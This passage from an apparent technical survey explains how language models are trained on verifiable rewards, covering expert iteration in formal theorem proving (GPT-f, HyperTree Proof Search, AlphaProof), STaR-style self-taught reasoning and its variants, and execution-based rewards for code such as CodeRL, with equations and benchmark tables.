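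To test the curriculum, the researchers generated 5,600 inequalities by composing well-known ones to varying depths, and supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. The loop eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth, while a model that made repeated attempts without retraining proved none of them. The number is small, but it shows that retraining solved problems that additional sampling did not.

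The gains were modest on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised school competition problems. The researchers wrote 327 more statements in a similar style for training, and the loop proved 100 of them. With 64 attempts per problem, the score on the 244-problem test set rose from 33.6% to 36.6%, or about seven problems. Each attempt is a complete search that can sample 4,096 tactics, so pass@64 here allows far more sampling than it does for a language model that writes 64 answers. The full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computation on a single A100 graphics chip.

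Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, brought the search closer to AlphaZero's. Their policy and value estimate came from one network of 600 million parameters, which they pretrained on mathematics papers and fine-tuned on human proofs. A simulation in Go follows a single path, but HyperTree Proof Search selects one tactic for a goal and then descends into all the subgoals that the tactic creates. It values the parent goal at the product of the subgoals' values:

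$$v(g) = \prod_{c} v(c).$$

If a tactic leaves one subgoal with an estimated 0.9 probability of a proof and another with 0.1, its value in that simulation is the product, 0.09, which is low even though one subgoal is easy. The formula treats the subgoals as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

Training ran continuously. The machines searching for proofs fetched new network weights every five minutes, which worked better in the group's own environment than updating every hour or every six hours. Lample and colleagues contrast their "online training" with expert iteration, which they take to mean a loop with long, separate rounds. Under the London group's definition, their method is the online form of expert iteration.

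They trained the policy on different search data from what had worked best in Hex. Training it on the search's preferences at all well-visited goals, as AlphaZero does, gave 54.4% on Metamath test theorems, while training only on the shortest proof found for each theorem gave 57.4%. In the group's own environment, the corresponding figures were 37.5% and 71.3%. This is probably because a proof search spends much of its time on goals that don't lead to a proof, and its preferences there are poor examples to imitate.

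In the main Metamath experiment, online training raised the share of test theorems proved from 61.2% to 72.4%, with 32 searches per theorem. The paper's headline figure of 82.6% is for theorems that the model had practised proving during training, without being given their proofs. On miniF2F, the model proved 40.6% of problems after 1,620 chip-days of training on statements written by Polu and colleagues, and 41.0% after practising on miniF2F's own validation problems.

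### AlphaProof

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One was a geometry program, and the other, AlphaProof, followed the approach of GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search at a much larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Nature* sixteen months later, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

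AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. The developers pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. AlphaProof proposes and tests tactics using a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which encourages short proofs. When a goal splits into subgoals, the goal's return equals that of the subgoal with the longest proof, which favours dividing a problem evenly.

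The largest change was in the supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations must have been inaccurate, but even an inaccurate translation is a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove, and the kernel can check either result. The main training run on these statements used about as much computation as a single Google TPU chip would perform in 80,000 days.

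For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats the loop on each problem separately. A generator writes many variants of the problem, including simplifications and generalisations, and the network trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad, this took two to three days for each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved, far longer than contestants get. One of them was the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

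Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaProof with its predecessors and with two newer provers, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose language models mix ordinary explanation with formal proof. PutnamBench consists of problems from an American undergraduate competition.

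| Prover | miniF2F test | PutnamBench test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with statement curriculum | 36.6% | – |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | – |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 chip-minutes per problem | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 500 chip-days per problem | 99.6% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F, so small differences in that column mean little. The budgets also differ enormously, and AlphaProof's figures exclude its main training run.

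Provers now solve nearly all of miniF2F, and work on formal proving in 2026 extends to other areas of mathematics. *CAM-Bench* (2026) is a Lean benchmark for computational and applied mathematics, and the prover OptProver uses continued training to adapt olympiad methods to optimization. Work on search also continues. *Reap* (2026) studies Monte Carlo proof search with a lightweight model, at a far smaller scale than AlphaProof.

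### When the expert is only a filter

Without search, these provers would be language models that write whole proofs, and a kernel would reject the wrong ones. A developer could still train the model on the accepted proofs and repeat the process. Whether this is expert iteration depends on what counts as an expert. Polu and colleagues describe the method broadly, as repeatedly training a model on trajectories it has sampled. Anthony and colleagues call tree search the "canonical" expert but allow others.

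A filter does have the properties that the definition needs. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the kernel accepts proof $y$ of statement $x$, and 0 otherwise. Sampling from the policy $\pi$ until the kernel accepts a proof amounts to sampling from

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,R(x,y')}.$$

An expert that samples many proofs from the policy and keeps only the valid ones is slower than the policy, but every proof it returns is correct. It also improves as the policy does. If 1% of the policy's proofs of a statement are valid, 100 samples will include at least one valid proof with probability 63%. If training raises the rate to 3%, the probability rises to 95%. Filtering is therefore expert iteration with a weak expert, provided it is repeated so that the improved policy produces the next set of attempts.

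Sampling complete proofs works poorly when the proofs are long. Suppose a proof needs ten particular steps and the policy proposes each with probability 0.1. A sampled proof then has a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten right. A search that samples 32 tactics at each goal has a 97% chance of including the right one at each step, and about a 70% chance of including all ten. The search must still find the right goals to expand among a great many, and it uses the value function to do this.

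A weaker expert also produces a weaker apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) tested expert iteration on Hex with three experts. The strongest was AlphaZero's tree search. The second strongest kept no tree but adjusted the network's weights during its simulations, and the third averaged the results of simulations from a fixed policy. The apprentices ranked in the same order as their experts, and the differences between the experts compounded over training. A tree is not essential, however, since training with the second expert produced a player that beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board.

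Keeping only complete proofs also discards the information in failed searches. In one variant of GPT-f's training, Polu and Sutskever kept the search but fed back only the complete proofs it found, with no value function. After two rounds, the 774-million-parameter model's success rate rose from 42.6% to 43.2%, compared with 47.2% when it also learned which goals the search had failed to resolve. A 160-million-parameter model gained more from the proofs alone, rising from 34.8% to 38.3%, and reached 40.7% when it also learned from the unresolved goals.

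With only a filter, the contrast between expert iteration and policy gradient largely disappears. The first training step on a fresh batch of accepted samples changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over all the samples in the batch. This is AlphaGo's policy gradient with failed attempts weighted 0 instead of −1. In Hex, the search found moves that the network would rarely have played. Here every example comes from the network's own samples, and training can only make some of them more likely.

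## Self-taught reasoning by keeping solutions that reach the right answer

A proof kernel can confirm every step of a formal proof. No comparable program exists for reasoning in ordinary English, but a program can still compare the final answer with a key. *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a training loop on that comparison. At the time, the usual ways to make a language model reason before answering were to pay people to write thousands of worked solutions for it to imitate, or to put a few worked examples in the prompt. The second method took little work but was usually less accurate than fine-tuning the model to give answers with no reasoning. STaR needs only the few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

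### One round of the loop

The researchers started from GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it a few-shot prompt, a text that shows several solved examples before the question the model has to answer. For commonsense questions the prompt had ten examples. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and its solution explains why a grocery cart is the most sensible of the five choices. Each round then has four steps:

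1. The current model reads the prompt and a training question, and writes a chain of thought and an answer. It uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token every time, so each question gets one attempt.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the solution if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the right answer as a hint, for example by writing "CORRECT" beside it in the list of choices, and the model tries again. If the new solution ends in the right answer, they keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
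4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the solutions kept in this round. The result is the current model for the next round.

The loop stops when accuracy no longer improves. Step 4 goes back to the original model to guard against overfitting, so progress passes from one round to the next only through the solutions.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. Given the answer, the model can work backwards to an explanation. Without this step, a question that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

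### Filtering as a policy gradient

Let $\pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ responds to question $x$ with chain of thought $c$ and answer $y$. If question $x_i$ has the key $y_i$, the expected number of correct answers over the training set is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_{c,\,y} \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y = y_i],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y = y_i]$ is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is an average over the model's own samples:

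$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,y) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y = y_i]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x_i)\Big].$$

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the wrong solutions contribute nothing to the policy gradient. Fine-tuning only on the solutions with right answers is therefore a policy gradient step, and it is the same update as training on proofs that a proof assistant's kernel has accepted.

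Wrong solutions get no penalty, but they still become less likely because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with AlphaGo's +1 and −1 would double the expected gradient without changing its direction. The new rewards are twice the old ones minus 1, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected gradient because the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. With a limited number of samples, though, the penalty changes how noisy the gradient estimate is.

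This equivalence holds for a single small step on fresh random samples, and STaR differs in several ways. It decodes greedily instead of sampling randomly, which reduces noise but biases which solutions the model explores. It also fine-tunes for many steps on the same batch, starting from the original weights instead of the ones that produced the solutions. The hinted solutions come from a different distribution, since the model wrote them with the answer in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues present the method as an approximation to a policy gradient, and it has the practical advantage of running on standard fine-tuning software.

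Zelikman and colleagues also name expert iteration, the loop used in Hex and theorem proving, as their inspiration. In STaR, comparison with the answer key serves as the expert, which they describe as fixed. They train no value function, and STaR does no search, so it doesn't explore alternatives partway through a solution.

### Results on GPT-J

The first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the carrying written out line by line. Given only worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. One round with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained to write the sum directly. The comparison is not quite even, because the direct model trained on 10,000 problems and STaR drew a new 10,000 from a pool of 50,000 in each round. Without hints, the model did poorly on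 sums of each length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

CommonsenseQA is a set of questions about everyday situations, each with five choices. Humans score about 89%.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), worked examples in the prompt | 55.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% |
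| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% |

The scores for STaR come from runs that also included the few-shot prompt during fine-tuning, which mattered a great deal. When the prompt was left out, STaR scored 60.9% without hints, hardly better than direct fine-tuning, and 69.9% with hints.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, while direct fine-tuning scored 5.8%. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint made little difference, adding solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions. By the end, STaR was training on less than 29% of the questions. Most of the training set was apparently still too hard for GPT-J, even with hints.

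Zelikman and colleagues also tried GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which could not get the loop started even on addition.

### More than one attempt per question

Greedy decoding yields at most one solution per question. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead drew 100 random samples per question in a single round. Their method, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), starts by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They sampled from these fine-tuned models, discarded solutions with wrong answers, and used Python to recompute the equations and remove solutions with arithmetic errors. They then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human solutions, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set.

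Training on its own correct solutions raised the accuracy of LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 41.7%. The model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model produced almost 89 , fewer than three of them distinct, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before training, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the number of correct ones. Pooling correct solutions from several LLaMA models gave about 13 distinct ones per question and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%.

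With pooled data, a small model learns partly from larger ones and is no longer entirely self-taught. The term "rejection fine-tuning" is now also used for methods that rely even less on self-teaching. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes it as a widely used method for mathematics in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the candidate solutions.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a method called ReST-EM to PaLM 2, a much larger family of Google models. ReST-EM combines random sampling with repeated rounds and uses no hints. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems from the APPS benchmark. A test suite checked the programs. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the accepted solutions, using at most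 ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for the small PaLM 2 and 6.3 for the large one, so the gain did not shrink with model size as it had for LLaMA. The large model reached 41.9% after three rounds, slightly better than the 40.3% it reached after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and a second round made test results worse even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the smaller problem set.

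They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones. For about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once, they fine-tuned one copy on a human solution to each problem and another on a randomly chosen model solution to each. The copy trained on model solutions did better. They suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write anyway.

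Later methods differ in which model each round of training starts from. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR among those that restart from the original model, and four newer methods that continue from the latest one. When Singh and colleagues tested both options on code, accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems it had not trained on.

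### The expectation-maximisation reading

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the questions and the answers are known, and the missing part is the reasoning that connects them. The quantity to maximise for each question is the logarithm of the model's probability of success,

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y),$$

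where $y$ now stands for a whole solution, including its answer, and $R$ is 1 if the answer matches. The sum runs over every possible solution, which is far too many to compute. But for any distribution $q$ that gives probability only to correct solutions, Jensen's inequality provides a lower bound:

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} .$$

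The expectation step chooses the $q$ that maximises the bound for the current weights. This is $q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y)$, the distribution of samples that pass the filter, and it makes the bound equal to the true value. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and changes the weights to raise $\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples. Because the bound equalled the true value before this step, if the step raises the bound, the true value must rise at least as much.

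Suppose a model writes one correct solution to a problem with probability 0.06, a different correct solution with probability 0.02, and a wrong one otherwise. The expectation step discards the wrong solutions and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the maximisation step moves the model towards those probabilities. The filter therefore preserves the 3-to-1 ratio between the correct solutions, even if the rarer one is the better argument.

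The guarantee holds only for the training problems, and only if both steps are exact, so it doesn't rule out the decline on APPS. For large models, the practical advantage is that sampling and training become separate jobs, whereas an ordinary policy gradient has to collect new samples after every small change to the weights.

### Questions the model rarely solves

The two readings of filtering correspond to slightly different objectives. The policy gradient raises the average probability of success, while expectation-maximisation raises the average logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model solves one question 1% of the time and another 80% of the time. Raising either rate by one percentage point increases the policy gradient's objective by the same amount. Under expectation-maximisation, going from 1% to 2% increases the objective about 56 times as much as going from 80% to 81%.

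Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use this difference to explain why STaR neglects hard questions. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla\, p = p\,\nabla \log p ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of solving a question, so the policy gradient multiplies each question's contribution by $p$. In 32 random samples, the model will produce about 26 accepted solutions to the easier question and most likely none to the harder one. The limit of ten in ReST-EM narrows that gap without closing it.

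Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, stores one solution for each question. The initial solution comes from a model that can see the answer. At every training step, the current model tries the question again. If the new solution is correct, it replaces the stored one. If it is wrong, training uses the stored one, so a hard question still contributes to training once the method has found a correct solution to it.

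TRICE also uses failed attempts. Let $\beta$ be the share of recent attempts that were correct, say 0.9. If a new solution is correct, it gets a weight of only $1 - \beta$, or 0.1. If it is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored solution with weight 1 and lowers the probability of the wrong one with weight $\beta$, or 0.9. This does not change the average gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the average policy gradient, but it makes the gradient less noisy as the model improves.

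Phan and colleagues tested this on a medium-sized PaLM 2, tuning a set of numbers placed before the input rather than the model's weights. On the 27 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE averaged 72.8%, plain rejection sampling 64.6% and STaR 62.0%. Most of these tasks had only 150 training examples, and STaR had nearly memorised one set of solutions, which greedy decoding then reproduced in the next round. On GSM8K, STaR reached 53.5% and found valid solutions for 80% of the training questions, while TRICE reached 74.7% and found them for 99%. Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling, but in their GSM8K results rejection sampling scored higher, at 77.9%. The results are therefore stronger evidence against STaR's greedy decoding than for TRICE's more elaborate method.

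### Right answers with wrong reasoning

All these methods treat a right answer as evidence of good reasoning, but flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the model must choose where he might have been. The choices include an airport and a train station, and the marked answer is train station. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' runs, the model wrote that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station (e)."

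The answer matches the key, so fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the solution, including the sentence about the airport and the "therefore" that does not follow from it. The model had picked up this habit because the researchers had left some hints in the training examples for that run, and it had learned that the hinted choice was always correct, whatever its reasoning implied.

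Lucky guesses have the same effect. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always gets those right, and guesses on the rest. With five choices, guessing gets another 12% of the questions right, so 23% of the accepted solutions contain bad reasoning. With two choices, the share is 43%. If a guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, as it might when the answer is a number, the share falls to about 0.15%. Zelikman and colleagues accordingly list yes-or-no questions as a poor fit for STaR and call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

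Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. Phan and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a separate model to propose solutions given the correct answer. It produced nearly the same reasoning as a model without the answer, including the mistakes, and then gave the correct answer at the end.

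The evidence on random sampling is less consistent. Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more bad reasoning and worse models. On addition problems, the written-out working gradually became meaningless. Yet RFT, ReST-EM and TRICE all sample at random and improved their models. Phan and colleagues also saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but these did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that their stronger base model was more likely to reason well from the start. These improvements were measured only by answers, so they don't show that the reasoning was sound.

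*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically when bad reasoning disappears over repeated training. In its simplest case, a question takes two steps with two options each. One mistake leads to a wrong answer, but two mistakes cancel out. If the model takes each step correctly with probability 0.6, both steps are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. So 52% of solutions reach the right answer and are kept, and 31% of those contain wrong reasoning. If training reproduces the kept solutions exactly, the probability of a correct step rises to $0.36/0.52$, or 0.69. The share of kept solutions with wrong reasoning then falls to 17% in the next round and 4% in the one after.

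If the probability of a correct step starts at 0.4 instead, the model again gets 52% of answers right, but most of the accepted solutions now contain two mistakes. Training then teaches the model to reach the right answer almost every time by making both mistakes. Chang and colleagues prove that the loop converges on correct reasoning if the model is better than chance at every step, or equal to chance at one step and better at all the others. Their proof assumes that each step depends only on the one before it, and it doesn't cover hints. They also ran the loop on three small models, including GPT-2, and report that the results followed the predicted curves. GPT-2 therefore probably failed in the original experiments because its starting accuracy on that task was poor, not because of a fixed limit of the model.

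### Putting the rejected solutions to use

STaR, RFT and ReST-EM discard every wrong solution, and on hard problems most of the model's solutions are wrong. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses these wrong solutions to train a verifier that ranks solutions. The generator, the model that writes the solutions, still learns only from correct ones.

To train the verifier, they paired correct solutions with wrong solutions to the same problem. A problem with 12 correct and 4 wrong samples offers up to 48 pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally apply to pairs ranked by people. For each pair, with correct solution $y^+$ and wrong solution $y^-$, the loss is

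$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-)\big), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $V$ is the verifier, $G$ is the generator after its initial fine-tuning on the original training solutions, and $\beta$ is here a constant that controls how far $V$ may move from $G$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from human preference training, with the checker's verdicts in place of the annotators' choices.

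At test time there is no answer key, so V-STaR's generator writes 64 solutions and its verifier picks one. After three rounds of 16 samples per problem on LLaMA 2 and Code Llama models, V-STaR was 4 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Part of its lead over STaR comes from choosing among 64 solutions, while STaR generates only one. But V-STaR also beat the same design trained in a single round with the same total number of samples, so repeating the rounds helped too. The generator improves with each round, so the verifier trains on more convincing mistakes.

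Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that discarding failures also harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. They ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect. Their remedy keeps the wrong solutions as training examples for this yes-or-no question. They trained six models on MATH and measured the following:

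| Model | Accuracy before and after STaR | Calibration error before training | After STaR | After EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

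These results only weakly support the general claim. STaR clearly damaged calibration in one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, and on GSM8K it reduced that model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. The evidence for the remedy, training on the yes-or-no question, is stronger, at least in larger models. It gave lower calibration error and slightly higher accuracy than STaR in all four models with 3 billion parameters or more, but it made calibration worse in the two smallest models.

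## Running programs to score them

Many different programs can do the same job, so developers usually score a model's code by running it, which is called execution feedback, instead of comparing it with an answer key. The result determines the model's reward. Checks range from whether the program compiles to whether it is correct for every input, and each misses different mistakes.

One example is a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

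| Check | A wrong program that still gets through |
|---|---|
| It compiles | One that misspells a variable and crashes when it runs |
| It runs without crashing | One that always returns False |
| It passes the given tests | One that is right for the tested years and wrong for others |
| It returns the right output | One that reaches the right result by the wrong route |
| It is formally verified | One that satisfies a specification that is too weak |

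The output check suits programs that run once to answer one question, such as database queries. In formal verification, a person specifies what the program must do for every input, and a checker searches for a proof that the program meets that specification, without running the program. The result can set a reward just as a test result can.

### Coded rewards with little or no pretraining

Researchers trained text generators with rewards computed by code before large pretrained language models existed, so this early work shows what the rewards did without such models. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to translate sentences, write headlines and caption images. These tasks have no program to run, but code computed the reward, using BLEU for translations and captions and ROUGE-2 (the share of the reference's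 word pairs that appear in the output) for headlines.

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE, the policy-gradient rule used in AlphaGo's second training stage, to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and a network with random weights almost never writes one that resembles the reference.

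Their method, MIXER, first trains the network to imitate the reference texts. On one of their datasets, this narrows the network's likely next words from 10,000 to roughly 50. MIXER then uses the policy gradient to train only the last two or three words of each text, while imitation continues on the rest. Over several rounds, it extends the policy gradient to the whole text. Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2 on headlines, and BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 on translations and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captions.

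The gains depended on which metric was used as the reward. A headline-writing network trained with ROUGE-2 as its reward scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of a network trained only by imitation. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to its settings, including the schedule for moving from imitation to reinforcement learning.

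*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to turn a question into a short program that looks up the answer in Freebase, a database with 82 million nodes and 23,000 kinds of relation. The training data contained questions and answers but no reference programs to imitate. The reward was the F1 score of the program's output, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that are returned. A program that returns two of four correct names and nothing else scores $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 / (1 + 0.5)$, or 0.67.

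The interpreter listed the valid next tokens at every step, which cut the number of relations to choose from to fewer than 100 on average. But REINFORCE alone reached an average F1 of only 47.8 (out of 100) on validation questions, because the network rarely wrote a good program at first and the policy gradient had little to reinforce.

Liang and colleagues therefore added a memory. A wide search tried many programs for each question and stored the best one, the network trained on the stored programs, and the improved network guided the next search. This method alone scored 60.1. They then restarted REINFORCE from a randomly initialized network but reserved a tenth of the weight for each question's stored program, even if the network itself gave it almost none. Combining the two methods raised the score to 67.2. On test questions, the combination scored 69.0, compared with 66.8 for the best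 earlier system trained on answers alone and 71.7 for that same system when trained on human-written programs.

A stored program can produce the right answer by accident. If someone died in the city where they were born, a program that looks up the birthplace will correctly answer a question about the place of death, and training on that program will reinforce the wrong relation.

Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, did have reference queries, for 80,654 questions about tables from Wikipedia. They wanted an execution reward because SQL, the standard database query language, allows a query's conditions in any order. If the reference asks for people who are "over 18 and male", imitation penalises "male and over 18", although both queries return the same rows. After a warm-up by imitation, they trained the part of the network that writes the conditions on this reward:

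$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the query is invalid,} \\ -1 & \text{if it runs but returns the wrong result,} \\ +1 & \text{if it returns the right result.} \end{cases}$$

The share of test queries with the right result rose from 35.9% for an earlier general-purpose model to 59.4%, but most of the gain came from the network's design. Limiting the output to words from the question, column names and SQL keywords raised the share to 53.3%, and splitting the query into three parts raised it to 57.1%. The execution reward added the last 2.3 points. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) cites later work that also found limited benefit from reinforcement learning on this task, and that attributed this to generating unordered conditions as a sequence.

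A wrong query could also return the right result. Zhong and colleagues point out that a query counting the names attached to a social security number gives the same total as one counting the numbers, unless two people with different names share that number.

Both query-writing networks used pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. Other researchers had fitted these vectors to large amounts of text. Removing them lowered the F1 score of Liang and colleagues' system by 5.5 points.

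### CodeRL: the reward meets a pretrained code model

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, applied an execution reward to CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter language model that they had pretrained on public code. They trained it on 5,000 problems from APPS, the benchmark that ReST-EM later used. An APPS problem comes with about 21 tests and 23 correct human programs on average. The reward for a program $y$ has four levels:

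$$r(y) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if it does not compile,} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it crashes,} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it fails any test,} \\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test.} \end{cases}$$

Two additions make this reward more informative. The first is a comparison program $y^b$, which the model writes by greedy decoding. Training uses the sample's reward minus the comparison program's reward. If the comparison program fails a test, a sample that passes every test gets $1.0 - (-0.3) = 1.3$ and a sample that crashes gets $-0.3$. If the comparison program does not compile, a sample that runs but fails its tests gets $+0.7$, so training makes a wrong program more likely.

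The second addition is a critic, a smaller network that learns to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. A single misplaced space can stop a Python program from compiling, and an equal penalty on every token would punish all the sound code around it. The critic therefore gives each token $y_t$ a weight $q_t$, the probability it assigns at that point to the outcome that actually occurred. The weights change in proportion to

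$$\big(r(y) - r(y^b)\big) \sum_t q_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is the program so far. The critic is a learned verifier, but during training it only distributes a reward that the tests have already set.

Le and colleagues also needed a warm start. CodeT5 imitated the human programs for up to ten epochs, or passes through the data. The researchers then trained the critic, and finally trained CodeT5 on imitation and the execution reward together. Their comparison of training methods isolates what the reward added:

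| Training after the warm start | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| More imitation | 1.50% | 2.26% |
| Execution reward only | 1.64% | 2.56% |
| Imitation and execution reward | 2.20% | 3.10% |

The gain of 0.20 points in pass@1 amounts to ten of the 5,000 test problems. Pass@1 was below the warm start's without the critic (1.62%) or without the comparison program (1.36%). Pretraining on more Python code with an added next-token objective had produced a larger gain, raising pass@1 from 1.30% to 2.00% when the model was then trained only by imitation on APPS.

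CodeRL's headline results are higher, at 2.69% for pass@1 and 20.98% for pass@1000, but the programs were generated differently. At test time, the system runs each program on the example tests in the problem statement. It rewrites the later part of programs that pass. If none pass, it sends the most promising failures to a repair model. This procedure alone raised pass@1000 from 17.78% to 20.98%. CodeT5 still beat a fine-tuned GPT-J nearly eight times its size, which scored 1.82% on pass@1.

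Two projects from 2023 changed the details of the reward. PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also rewards structural similarity to working code. *RLTF* generates new programs throughout training and gives finer feedback based on the type of error. Its developers sorted the errors into types by hand, and they list as a limitation that this scheme is hard to move to other programming languages.

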